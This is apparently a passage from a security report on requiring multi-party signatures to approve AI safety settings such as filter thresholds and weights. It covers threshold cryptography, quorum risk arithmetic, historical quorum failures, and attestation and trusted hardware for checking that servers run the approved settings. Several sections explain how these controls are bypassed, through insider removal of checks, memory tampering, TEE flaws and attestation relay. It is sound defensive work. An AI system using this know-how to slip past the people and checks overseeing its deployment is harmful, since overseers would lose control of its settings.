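The signature consists of the commitment and the answer. The nonce hides the private key, which anyone could otherwise work out by dividing the answer by the challenge.

In FROST, a coordinator, usually a server, passes messages between the keyholders. The coordinator holds no secrets. Signing takes two rounds:

1. Each participating keyholder's device picks two nonces, keeps them secret and sends the two matching commitments to the coordinator.
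2. The coordinator sends every participant the message and the full list of commitments. Each device checks them, calculates the challenge, returns its part of the answer and deletes its nonces.

The coordinator then adds the parts together and checks the signature before releasing it.

The small example above shows why the addition works. Suppose keyholders 1 and 3 take part with the nonces 6 and 9, and the challenge is 2. Keyholder 1 multiplies the weight, the share and the challenge to get 10 × 8 × 2 = 160, or 7 modulo 17, then adds the nonce to get 13. Keyholder 3 gets 8 × 14 × 2 = 224, or 3, and adds the nonce to get 12. The coordinator adds 13 and 12 to get 25, or 8. A single signer with the key 5 and the nonce 15 (6 + 9) would get the same signature, since 15 + 2 × 5 is also 25, but the keyholders produced it without anyone calculating the key.

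The real protocol uses two nonces because earlier threshold schemes for Schnorr signatures were open to forgery. Each device multiplies its second nonce by a number that depends on the message and on everyone's commitments, so its part of the answer is useless for any other message or group. A device must also never reuse a nonce. In the simplified example, anyone with two answers that used the same nonce and different challenges could calculate the keyholder's share.

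According to Connolly and colleagues, a forger who controls the coordinator and n − 1 keyholders still can't produce a signature. Blocking a signature is much easier, because one participant can make it fail by sending a wrong answer or none. The coordinator can identify whoever sent a wrong answer and start again without them, but the company needs its own way to notice keyholders who don't respond. A separate protocol, ROAST, runs on top of FROST and handles such failures.

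FROST has two weak points that matter for safety settings. The first is how the shares are created. In the simplest arrangement, a trusted dealer creates the whole key, splits it and deletes it. This is another point at which the key is exposed, though it happens only once and the company can do it in a witnessed key ceremony. Alternatively, the keyholders can generate their shares jointly, so that the whole key never exists, but RFC 9591 leaves the details to other documents. The second weak point is a device that signs whatever the coordinator sends. Connolly and colleagues recommend that each participant check the message before signing. If each device displays the whole manifest, a keyholder can see whether the filter threshold is 0.80 or 0.99.

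### Standards and quantum computers

RFC 9591 is an informational document from a research group, not an internet standard. NIST has not standardised threshold signatures either, and its notes on threshold versions of Schnorr-type signatures are still a draft, dated August 2022. Even so, one version of FROST produces signatures that existing software for Ed25519, a common signature method, accepts without changes.

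The agency opened a larger effort in January 2026 with a public call for proposals, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026). The call gathers reference material for experts to examine and may lead to recommendations later. NIST lists 60 preliminary proposals from three rounds, the last of which ended with talks on 13 October 2026. The proposals cover signatures, encryption and other tools. Complete submissions were originally due by 19 October, but NIST later said it would confirm the deadlines only after the third round. In the call, NIST expected a first report in about 2027.

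A large quantum computer could break FROST by calculating the private key from the public one. NIST plans to disallow signature methods with this weakness by 2035, except in combination with a quantum-resistant method. Threshold versions of the resistant methods are at an early stage. Three teams, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, have proposed ways to produce threshold signatures with ML-DSA, one of NIST's quantum-resistant standards. Mithril and TALUS have declared patents that may apply. The ATMACA team is working on the signature method FALCON, and the Haystack team is working on signatures built from hash functions.

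Separate signatures can be used before this research is finished, because each keyholder can sign with ordinary ML-DSA and the servers can count the signatures. Each signature takes up a few kilobytes, which is negligible next to a terabyte of weights. However, few certified HSMs support ML-DSA so far.

For safety settings, separate signatures are probably the better choice. A threshold signature is most useful when the checking software accepts only one signature or when the signers want to stay anonymous, but an AI developer writes its own checking software and should want a record of who approved what. The main drawback of separate signatures is that replacing a keyholder means changing the list of public keys on every server, whereas with a threshold signature the keyholders could replace their shares without any change to the servers. An attacker could try to exploit the procedure for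 changing the list, so the company should require a quorum of the existing keyholders to sign each new one.

### Choosing n and m

Choosing n and m requires balancing the risks of two kinds of failure. In a wrongful approval, an attacker controls at least n keys and can sign anything. In a lockout, fewer than n keyholders are available, and the company can't sign even an urgent correction.

Suppose an attacker compromises each key with probability p over some period, such as a year, and that each keyholder is unavailable with probability q when the company needs a signature. If these events are independent, the binomial formula gives both risks:

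P(wrongful approval) = Σ C(m, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ⁱ, for i from n to m

P(lockout) = Σ C(m, i) × (1 − q)ⁱ × qᵐ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to n − 1

C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i keyholders out of m. In the upper formula, i is the number of compromised keys, and in the lower one, it is the number of available keyholders.

The values p = 5% and q = 10% used here are illustrative, not measured. Under a 3-of-5 rule, there are ten ways to choose three compromised keys, each with probability 0.05³ × 0.95², which adds up to about 0.113%. Four or five compromised keys add another 0.003%, for a total of about 0.12%.

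| Rule | Wrongful approval | Lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 5% | 10% |
| 1-of-5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 41% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.003% | 0.09% |

Compared with a single keyholder, the 3-of-5 rule cuts the risk of wrongful approval by a factor of more than 40 and the risk of lockout by a factor of more than 11. Requiring all five keyholders would make a wrongful approval extremely unlikely, but it would leave the company unable to sign on two days out of five. It would also give every keyholder a veto, which Shamir warned could paralyse a group.

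Adding keys doesn't improve security by itself. Under a 1-of-5 rule, an attacker needs only one of the five keys, so the company is worse off than with a single key. Brandão and colleagues make a similar point about threshold schemes in general and warn against assuming that a higher threshold always means higher security.

Shamir suggested m = 2n − 1, which requires a simple majority, such as 3-of-5 or 5-of-9. With a 3-of-5 rule, a company can still sign after losing two keys, and an attacker who steals two keys cannot sign. In the table, moving from 3-of-5 to 5-of-9 reduces both risks further, but the company has to find, equip and train four more people.

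Replacing shares regularly also lowers the risk, because the attacker has to compromise n shares between two replacements. If the company replaces its shares every quarter, so that p is about 1.25% per quarter, the yearly risk under the 3-of-5 rule falls from 0.12% to about 0.008%. This assumes that the attacker loses access at each replacement, since an attacker who still controls a keyholder's laptop can steal the new share too.

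A lockout can be temporary or permanent. Tahoe-LAFS, a project for storing files across many machines, makes a similar distinction between interruptions such as power failures and permanent losses such as a destroyed disk. If a keyholder is on a flight, the company can usually wait until the next day. If three of the five keys are permanently lost, the company can never sign another manifest with that set of keys, and its servers will reject the current one when it expires. Each keyholder's device therefore needs a well-guarded backup.

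A company can require different numbers of signatures for different changes. If manifest 42 turns out to let dangerous answers through, a delay in restoring the 0.50 threshold does harm, while wrongly tightening the filter mostly annoys students. The servers could therefore require two signatures to lower the filter threshold and three or four to raise it, since they can automatically compare the new threshold with the current one. Changes to weights or a system prompt should always need the larger quorum, because a server has no simple way to determine which of two models is safer.

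### When one event compromises every key

The formulas assume that one compromised key makes the next no more likely. Real keys often fail together. If all five keyholders use the same model of HSM, one flaw in its firmware may expose all five keys. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If the probability of such an event is c, the overall risk becomes

P(total) = c + (1 − c) × P(wrongful approval)

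With c = 1%, again an illustrative figure, the risk under the 3-of-5 rule rises nearly tenfold, from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Under the 5-of-5 rule, it rises more than 30,000-fold, from 0.00003% to 1%. Adding keyholders hardly helps, because the risk under the 5-of-9 rule is also 1%. No choice of n and m can reduce the total risk below c.

A single event, such as an outage of the company's login service, can also make all the keyholders unavailable at once. A 1% chance of such an event roughly doubles the lockout risk under the 3-of-5 rule, from 0.86% to 1.8%.

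A company with a quorum rule should usually work next on reducing the risks its keys share. Halving the shared risk lowers the total risk for a 3-of-5 rule from 1.1% to 0.6%, while halving the risk to each individual key, from 5% to 2.5%, lowers the total only to 1.0%.

Diversity reduces the shared risk, and each type of diversity protects against different events:

- Different people, in different teams and places, make it harder for one bribe, threat or deceptive message to win over a quorum.
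- Different devices limit the damage from a hardware or firmware flaw like the one in Infineon's key generation.
- Different software matters most for the program that displays the manifest. If all the keyholders use the same one, a single malicious update could show them a filter threshold of 0.80 while they sign 0.99.
- Different employers protect against a chief executive who can dismiss anyone who refuses to sign. If the employers are also in different countries, one government will find it harder to compel a quorum.

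Limiting the number of keys that depend on the same device model, program, administrator or employer to n − 1 is enough to stop a single flaw from exposing the n keys an attacker needs. To prevent lockouts, no more than m − n keys should depend on any one of them. Under a 3-of-5 rule, both limits are two, so three different HSM models are enough for five keyholders. A company that employs three of the five keyholders exceeds the limit, however carefully it chooses the devices.

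Diversity means that some of the devices will be less familiar and some of the keyholders less experienced. Suppose diversity raises the risk to each key from 5% to 7% but cuts the shared risk from 1% to 0.1%. The total risk under the 3-of-5 rule still falls, from 1.1% to about 0.4%.

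## How multi-party approval has failed and held in other fields

Most of the evidence on how approval rules work in practice comes from outside AI. Cryptocurrency companies have the most experience of attacks, because a thief who gets past the approval rule can take hundreds of millions of dollars in minutes. The other cases come from an election, an industrial plant, the internet's address system and the US nuclear forces. Together, these cases overrepresent failures, because thefts make the news and nobody reports an attack that a thief abandoned for lack of one more key.

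### Three valid signatures on the wrong transaction

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept much of its money in a cold wallet, meaning one whose keys stay off the internet. A payment from it needed signatures from three of six keyholders, who reviewed each transaction on a web page run by an outside company, Safe{Wallet}. On 21 February 2025 they approved what looked like a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet. According to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025), they had actually signed an update to the program that controlled the cold wallet, and the update gave the attackers control of it. The attackers took $1.46 billion within 13 blocks, or under three minutes at Ethereum's usual pace. Most of it was ether, Ethereum's currency. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that they took 401,347 ether.

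On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested that the attackers had compromised several signers' devices. The forensic firm Sygnia later traced the attack to one Safe developer's computer, as The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reported. From there the attackers planted malicious code in the online storage that held Safe's web page. Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, reports that they planted the code two days before the theft and removed it two minutes after. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* adds that the code acted only on Bybit's wallets, so Safe's other customers saw nothing unusual. The FBI blamed the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea.

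The attackers did not need a private key. A 3-of-6 rule stops a bad transaction only if one of the three signers notices a problem, and in this case all three relied on the same page. Requiring all six signatures would not have helped if the other three keyholders had relied on that page too.

The signers had one more chance to catch the swap, because their hardware signing devices had their own screens. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said they approved the transaction without checking its full details on those screens. This was careless, but such screens often show a complicated transaction as raw data or a hash, which few people can match to the transfer they intend.

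Sygnia found no flaw in Safe's blockchain programs and no break-in at Bybit itself. Safe rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced all its credentials, DL News reported. This shut out the intruder, but the signers still depended on the same web page.

The attackers got the quorum to approve a transaction that removed the quorum requirement, rather than a payment that would have moved only one sum. An attacker with access to an AI company's release server might do the same by presenting a new list of keyholders as a routine manifest. Any change to that list should therefore look different on the keyholders' screens from every other request.

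### Five of nine keys within one intruder's reach

The Ronin bridge, run by the game company Sky Mavis, moved cryptocurrency between Ethereum and the company's own blockchain. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators, which were servers that each held a private key. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine, which was just acceptable in principle because it was one short of the number needed to approve a withdrawal.

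Ronin's *Back to Building*, the company's account of the theft, explains where the fifth signature came from. In November 2021 Sky Mavis asked the Axie DAO, a separate organisation that ran another validator, for help with a rush of users. The DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. In March 2022 an attacker who had tricked one employee got into Sky Mavis's systems, took control of its four validators and used the old permission to obtain the DAO's signature. Two transactions emptied the bridge of 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar.

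Sky Mavis noticed the theft six days later. Ronin's *Community Alert* says the company learned of it from a user who couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large outflows.

Afterwards the company promised to require eight of nine signatures, according to Fortune (2022). That would have stopped this attacker, who had five, but it would also make lockout more likely. Sky Mavis had originally chosen five because some validators kept falling behind the blockchain, according to a question-and-answer page reposted by ChainCatcher. If each validator were unavailable 10% of the time, the illustrative figure used earlier for keyholders, the risk of lockout would rise from 0.09% to about 23%.

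The company also raised the number of validators to 11, aimed for 21 within three months, and planned to have a person check very large withdrawals. It credited the extra validators with fixing the vulnerability, but this is only partly convincing. More validators make a quorum harder to collect, but the direct remedy was to cancel the old permission and give every later one an end date. A company that counts its independent keys should count everyone who can get a key to sign, including through delegated permissions and backups, as well as the named holders.

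### One lost key and a void election

In 2025, members of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of cryptographers, voted in its election through Helios, an online system that encrypts the ballots. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and the count required all three parts, so that no two trustees could together read individual votes or determine the outcome. One trustee then permanently lost his part, so the votes could not be counted. IACR (2025) called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", declared the election void and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December.

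A 3-of-3 rule makes sense only if collusion is a much bigger danger than loss. heise online's *WTF* observes that the cryptographers seem to have thought it was. They have since adopted a 2-of-3 rule and a written procedure for trustees. Two trustees could now read the votes together, but for a learned society's elections the lower risk of loss is probably worth it.

Losing a signing key does less damage than losing a decryption key, as long as the other keyholders can still form a quorum and sign a new list of keys without it. An n-of-n rule requires every key, so after losing one, the company would have to install new public keys on its servers without a valid signature, which a well-protected server should refuse.

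### A physical lock left open

A safety controller is a computer that shuts down an industrial process when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Someone who can rewrite its program can disable the last automatic protection against an explosion. The Triconex Tricon, a controller made by Schneider Electric, therefore has a key switch on its front panel. Engineers turn the key to "program" to change the controller's memory and to "run" to block changes. The switch is the closest precedent for a hardware lock on the safety settings of an AI system.

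In 2017 attackers installed malware, now called Triton, on Tricon safety controllers at an industrial plant. In Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, Kling, a Schneider Electric representative, describes three mistakes by the plant. It had connected the safety system to a wider company network, left a Windows workstation linked to the controllers open to attack, and left the key in the program position. The US government's advisory, ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, confirms that the malware could not deploy its payload with the key in any other position.

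Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric* reports that, once inside, the malware exploited a flaw in the controller's firmware, ran with the highest privileges and waited for instructions to read or change memory. The plant discovered it because two controllers went into their safe state and stopped the process. The plant lost production, but the attackers would have remained in place if the controllers had kept running.

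SecurityWeek reports Schneider's view that the attack would have failed if the plant had followed recommended practice. This seems right about the switch, though a manufacturer has an interest in stressing its customer's mistakes. The lock itself worked, but it relied on one person remembering to turn it back after every change, with no second person to check and no mechanism to enforce this.

After the attack, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommended that operators' screens show an alarm whenever the switch is in program mode, and that staff remove the key and store it securely. By 2022, Schneider had newer controllers that the FBI said reduced the risk from this kind of attack, though the FBI still urged vigilance.

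An AI company repeats the plant's mistake if it leaves a quorum login to its HSM open. Requiring a new login for every signature prevents this and is only a minor irritation. Putting a key switch on every server would be much less practical. A plant has a limited number of safety controllers, and an engineer can walk to them, but an AI developer may run its models on thousands of machines in several countries. The developer can put a physical lock on the signing device, but the machines running the models will have to rely on checking signatures.

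### The key at the root of the internet

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. The chain of signatures begins with a single root key, which the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps in HSMs inside safes at two sites, in California and Virginia. IANA is part of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names.

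About every three months, staff and outside volunteers meet at one of the sites to use the key. At least three of the seven volunteers assigned to that site must take part, and the group follows a published script. *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (Schneier, 2020) describes how everyone present checks each step while the public watches a live stream. After a few hours, the participants separate the parts, seal them and return them to the safes. The ceremonies began in 2010, and no misuse of the key has come to light.

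On 11 February 2020, one day before the 40th ceremony, staff doing routine maintenance found that one of the two safes in California would not open. The fault posed no threat to the contents (IANA, *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020). The organisers considered moving the event to Virginia, where they had a complete replica of the site (Davies, *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, 2020). A locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock (The Register, 2020), and the ceremony went ahead about three days late. The delay did no harm because ICANN prepares its signatures a quarter in advance, which left several weeks in reserve.

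The pandemic was a harder test because the volunteers could not travel to the key-signing ceremony. Domain Incite reported that without a ceremony, checks of DNSSEC signatures would have started to fail in July 2020. ICANN held the ceremony in April with minimal staff. As Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* explains, four volunteers sent in the keys to their safe deposit boxes, and employees stood in for them. They produced signatures to cover nine months instead of the usual three.

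This kept the system running, but it suspended the independence the volunteers were there to provide. For one day, employees of a single organisation handled more than enough keys for a quorum, with the live stream as the main outside check. The larger supply of signatures was also a compromise, because a signature cannot be recalled before it expires. The plan is a fairly good model for an emergency because ICANN's board approved it beforehand and the organisation announced it publicly. A company that improvised the same exception in private would be much harder to trust.

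Replacing the root key took more patience than using it, because many machines around the world needed the new one. ICANN planned the change for October 2017 but postponed it when new measurements suggested that many network operators were not ready, according to BTW Media's *ICANN made the DNSSEC root key rollover a public test*. It made the change with few problems a year later, after public comment and a revised plan. Microsoft, by contrast, had stopped replacing its login-signing keys after an outage.

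### Two-person control and the eight zeros

US Minuteman missile crews work under a two-man rule, which requires two qualified people to watch each other whenever they are near nuclear weapons or the controls. A coded lock also prevents the missile from responding to launch commands until the crew unlocks it. Air Force Global Strike Command compares unlocking the missile to cocking a gun. The crew must then give what the Air Force calls a launch vote.

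No crew is publicly known to have launched a missile without authority. How much credit the coded locks deserve is less clear, because they may have kept out very few people for the first 15 years. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the early 1970s and later a researcher at Princeton, argued in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the locks, which former defence secretary Robert McNamara believed in, had given no real protection because the code was eight zeros. The Air Force told Congress that such a code had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

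Blair (2015) answered with Air Force documents. According to a manual in force in 1973, the code switches on the unlocking panel "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. The launch checklist had a crew member turn a switch to unlock the missiles but included no step for entering a code. The Air Force replaced the panels in 1977, and the March 1978 checklist includes that step. According to an official history that Blair quotes, the 1977 programme also removed the unlocking code from the launch control centres, so crews had to receive it with the launch order.

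The documents don't establish whether eight zeros on a panel count as a "code", and the denial may depend on that. But they strongly support Blair on the point that matters for security. Before 1977, a crew already had everything it needed to unlock its missiles, and the country relied on the crew's loyalty and the two-man rule.

Entering a wrong code would not have revealed this, because, as Blair recalls, the missiles rejected every other setting. A better test is whether the people in the room can open the lock using only what they already have. An AI company could run the same test by asking a few engineers to loosen a filter without a keyholder's help.

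According to Blair, the Air Force changed the panels to save money. It wanted fewer crews, which meant letting one crew member sleep on duty, so it needed a better lock to make up for the weaker two-man rule. He writes that crews had already been sleeping on duty in breach of the rule. Sleeping crew members can easily turn two-person control into one-person control, and the problem continued after the new panels were installed. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that three officers at Minot Air Force Base fell asleep in 2008 with launch code devices in their possession. They lost their certification for missile work and part of their pay.

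Neither protection restrains the person at the top. No member of the Cabinet can block a president's order for a nuclear strike (Jacobson, 2018, *Q&A*).

### What the remedies cost

An independent display would have been the most useful protection at Bybit. A second screen that used none of Safe's code could have shown the signers that they were about to replace the wallet's program. For a manifest, each keyholder's device could independently decode the text and highlight any changes from the previous version. The company would have to pay separate teams to write and maintain at least two such programs. The keyholders' time would cost less, since three people spending 15 minutes on each of four changes a month would spend three hours in total.

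A delay gives people time to object after the quorum has signed. At Bybit, three minutes passed between the signatures and the loss of the money, so even an hour's wait might have saved most of it. But a delay only helps if somebody is watching. The theft at Ronin went unnoticed for six days, so a one-day wait would probably have passed unnoticed as well. Somebody who did not sign the change should therefore get an alert through a different system and have the power to stop it.

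A waiting period also delays urgent corrections. The servers can apply a stricter filter threshold at once and hold only a looser one for 24 hours, just as they can require a different number of signatures for each. New weights should always wait, but a day's delay matters little to a company that releases a model every few weeks.

Recovery needs practice because people discover lost keys and jammed safes only when they try to use them. IANA's staff found the broken lock a day early because they were doing maintenance, and they had a second site and weeks of spare signatures. A company could ask every keyholder to sign a harmless test message each month, then replace any missing keys. Once or twice a year it should also practise signing at the backup site. It would have to pay for a second set of HSMs, secure rooms and travel. Test messages need a label that makes every server reject them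 as manifests, or someone could use the rehearsal to collect signatures for a real one.

Public witnesses make it harder to skip steps or invent exceptions quietly. ICANN can stream its ceremonies because the procedure contains little that an attacker could exploit. An AI company may have good reason to keep its filter settings and unreleased system prompts off camera. It could instead publish the version number and hash of each manifest, and let a few outside witnesses read the contents under a confidentiality agreement. The witnesses would need pay, training and enough independence to complain. Even then, they could confirm only that people followed the script, because a live stream can't show whether an HSM's firmware works as claimed.

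### Why AI settings are harder to approve

These precedents mostly concern actions that are rare, short and readable. Some safety settings resemble them, but others don't.

| What people approve | How often | Can they read it? | How a wrong approval comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large transfer from a cold wallet | Occasionally | Yes, if the display is honest | Money is missing |
| Signatures with the DNS root key | About four times a year | Yes, by following a script | Signature checks fail or public records don't match |
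| A missile launch | Never so far in war | Yes | Immediately |
| A new filter threshold | Perhaps monthly | Yes, but its effect needs testing | Possibly not at all |
| A new tool permission | Daily | Yes, one at a time | Often only after an incident |
| New model weights | Every few weeks or months | No | Possibly not at all |

Signing a manifest with a new threshold is most like the DNS ceremony, and the same precautions should work well for it. The comparison is weaker for weights, because approvers cannot read them and have to rely on test results. It is also weaker for tool permissions, because people who approve dozens a day will soon stop examining them, much as Bybit's signers trusted a transfer that seemed routine. For tool permissions, the quorum would do better to approve a short policy, such as a ban on internet access for any model under test, and let software check each permission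 against it.

The other difference is how soon people notice a failure. Cryptocurrency companies learned that their quorums were weak when they lost money, and a loss like Ronin's was bound to surface once customers tried to make withdrawals. A failed DNS signature would bring complaints from around the world. Loosening an AI system's weapons filter would not alert anyone in these ways, so an AI company might never learn that its quorum had failed.

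## Checking that the running system uses the approved settings

After a quorum signs manifest 43, which sets the filter threshold back to 0.50, the company's servers use the new threshold only if their software loads the manifest and checks it. An engineer who can deploy code to the servers could remove the check and run the filter at 0.99. The company therefore needs reliable evidence of what each machine is running, and ideally a way to withhold the model from any machine that isn't running the approved software and settings.

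### Signed model files

Free tools can already check the files that a server loads. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its program for signing models in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). A standard file format followed in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a list of the hashes of all of a model's files, with one signature over the whole list. The files can include weights, configuration files and training data. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the format, says Nvidia's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it.

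The format covers much of what a signed manifest needs. A filter threshold can go into a configuration file, and the program works with PKCS#11, so the signing key can stay inside an HSM. The company would have to add the approval rule itself.

Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived private keys. It issues a certificate that ties the signature to the login of a person or an automated job and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents this log as a way to stop a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name. That is a little optimistic, because an insider with the right login can still get a valid signature, and someone at the company has to notice it in the log.

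Both tools leave the original problem open, because the program that checks the signature runs on the server that the engineer controls.

### From power-on to a loaded model

A server starts in stages. A small built-in program loads a larger one, which loads the operating system, which loads the program that runs the model (here called the loader). With secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next before starting it. The manufacturer or owner fixes the first public key, or its hash, in the hardware. If the engineer installs a loader without a valid signature, the server won't start it. However, secure boot gives no evidence to anyone outside the machine, and it may accept an old loader with a known flaw if its signature is valid.

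Measured boot adds a record. Each stage hashes the next one before starting it and adds the hash to a protected register, a small store in the processor or a security chip:

new value = Hash(old value, hash of the next stage)

Until the machine restarts, software can only add to the register in this way and can't set it to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on every stage and their order. An altered loader can be detected because the operating system recorded its hash before it ran. The loader adds the hash of manifest 43 to a second register before it reads any of the settings.

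In the next step, called attestation, the processor signs a report of the register values with a key that its manufacturer has certified. The computer requesting the report supplies a new random number each time, and the processor signs that too, so an attacker can't reuse an old report.

Large models run mainly on AI accelerators, chips built for the calculations these models need. Accelerators have their own firmware and keys. Unmitigated Risk's timeline dates Nvidia's H100, the company's first accelerator with a protected mode, to 2023. The H100's report shows that the chip is genuine, which firmware it runs and whether the protected mode is on.

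The company can make all of this binding by storing the weights in encrypted form and leaving the decryption key on a separate key server, which applies this rule:

release the key if both reports are genuine and new, and the software values are on the approved list, and the manifest value matches manifest 43

The key server encrypts the key so that only the attested program can read it. The loader then decrypts the weights, compares their hash with the one in the manifest and starts the model. If an engineer removes the signature check, the server cannot decrypt the weights or run the model.

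| Step | What it proves | To whom | Whose root key it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | The startup software has a valid signature | The machine itself | The server's manufacturer or owner |
| Measurement | Which software and manifest the machine loaded | Nobody, until the processor signs the values | None |
| Processor attestation | A genuine processor recorded those values | The key server or an outside checker | Intel's or AMD's, sometimes a cloud provider's |
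| Accelerator attestation | The accelerator is genuine and in protected mode | The key server or an outside checker | Nvidia's, for its chips |
| Comparison with the manifest | The settings are the ones the quorum approved | The key server | The keyholders' |
| Key release | Only a matching machine can decrypt the stored weights | The owner of the weights | That of whoever controls the key server |

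This arrangement has two weak points. Researchers and training clusters may have unencrypted copies of the weights, and anyone with such a copy doesn't need the key server. The approved list is as sensitive as the manifest, since an engineer who can add the altered loader to it will get the key. Changes to the list should therefore need the same quorum, which is practical only if the loader is small and rarely changes.

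### Keeping the administrator out

An administrator could wait until the server has passed every check and then change the threshold in its memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this by isolating code and data from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others. In all three, the processor encrypts the protected memory. Cloud providers sell this as confidential computing.

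Running a large model in a TEE slows it only modestly. Phala Network, a company that sells TEE services, tested language models on Nvidia's H100 and H200 in 2024 and found a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical queries and almost none for large models and long texts. Most of the delay came from moving data between the processor and the accelerator, whereas a large model spends most of its time calculating inside the accelerator. Phala has an interest in reporting a low figure, but even 7% is well below the 23% of extra computing that Anthropic's older filter required. Nvidia claims that its later Blackwell chips run at nearly the same speed with TEE protection as without it.

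The Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security, a start-up, tried the idea on a harder case, in which someone else owns the machine. In the institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023), a model's owner leases it to a borrower, who runs it on the borrower's servers inside an Intel SGX enclave (a TEE for one program). The borrower can't copy the weights, and the owner can reliably measure how much computing the borrower uses and can switch the model off.

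The project showed that existing hardware can perform these functions, and the partners published the code. It did not show that the functions would withstand a determined borrower. The partners said the system was not necessarily deployable as it was, because it ran on ordinary Intel processors, which are slow for AI, and because some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. Two years later, researchers showed that such attacks can be cheap.

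### Who vouches for the machine

A company that rents its servers must also consider who signs the attestation report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, compares the three largest cloud providers. Google passes on Intel's signature without adding its own, so the report proves that a genuine Intel processor started the expected firmware. It doesn't prove that the processor is in a Google data centre, because the engineer could run the same firmware at home and get a report that looks identical.

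Microsoft does add a signature, but Intel's part of the report then covers a layer of Microsoft's software instead of the customer's, and outsiders can't confirm that this layer matches Microsoft's published source code. Amazon's Nitro has a single chain of signatures, ending at Amazon, which makes it easy to check. But Nitro doesn't encrypt memory or protect against an Amazon insider with physical access. The essay concludes that customers of all three have to trust the operator. Intel has designed a way for operators to sign for the particular processors they control, but the tools for it were not yet available when the essay appeared.

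A genuine report can also come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could let a user check a trustworthy server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, was among the affected systems. A key server with the same flaw could approve one machine and send the key for the weights to another.

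### Public logs of approved software

Even if every report is accurate, outsiders don't know which software measurements to expect. Apple addresses this in Private Cloud Compute, the service it announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple records the measurements of each production release in a public log and says it publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it. The user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested software appears in the log.

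The log uses a Merkle tree, like the one suggested earlier for tool permissions. Anyone who has saved an earlier top hash can check that the current log still contains all the old entries, so Apple can't delete one without being detected.

An AI company could log its manifests in the same way. If its apps connected only to servers with a logged manifest, the company could not secretly loosen the filter for one customer or government. It would have to log the looser manifest, and outsiders would see an entry that nobody had announced. They would see only a hash, not the threshold, but they could demand an explanation. The log would also stay current, because the apps would not connect to a server with an unlogged prompt. Willison found that xAI's published prompts fell behind because someone had to update them by hand.

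Even with the log, Apple's system depends on Apple, which designs the chips, certifies their keys, writes the software and runs the data centres. A log also can't show whether an approved setting is wise, and it deters nobody unless people outside the company read it.

### After the check

Attestation describes the machine at one moment. Suppose a server loads manifest 43 on the first day of the month and runs until the manifest expires 30 days later. If somebody changes the threshold in memory on the second day, the registers still contain the values from startup, so a new report would look the same as the old one.

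The TEE should prevent such a change, but several attacks have got around it. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes how researchers at the CISPA research centre in Germany ran their own code inside a protected virtual machine while it was running. The attacker needs administrator rights on the host, but a TEE is supposed to protect against someone with those rights. AMD rated the flaw as medium severity and released fixes for its main server chips in July and October 2025. Memory faults are another risk. Researchers have shown that corrupted bits in a graphics card's memory can make an AI model less accurate.

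Error-correcting memory stores extra bits alongside the data. A common version adds 8 bits to every 64, which is enough to repair one wrong bit and detect two. It works better against accidental faults than deliberate ones. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that it reduces performance by roughly 10% on the workstation cards that Nvidia advised customers to protect this way, and that it can slow the attacks but not stop them. It also doesn't protect against an intruder who changes the threshold through ordinary software, because the memory then stores extra bits that match the wrong number and detects no error.

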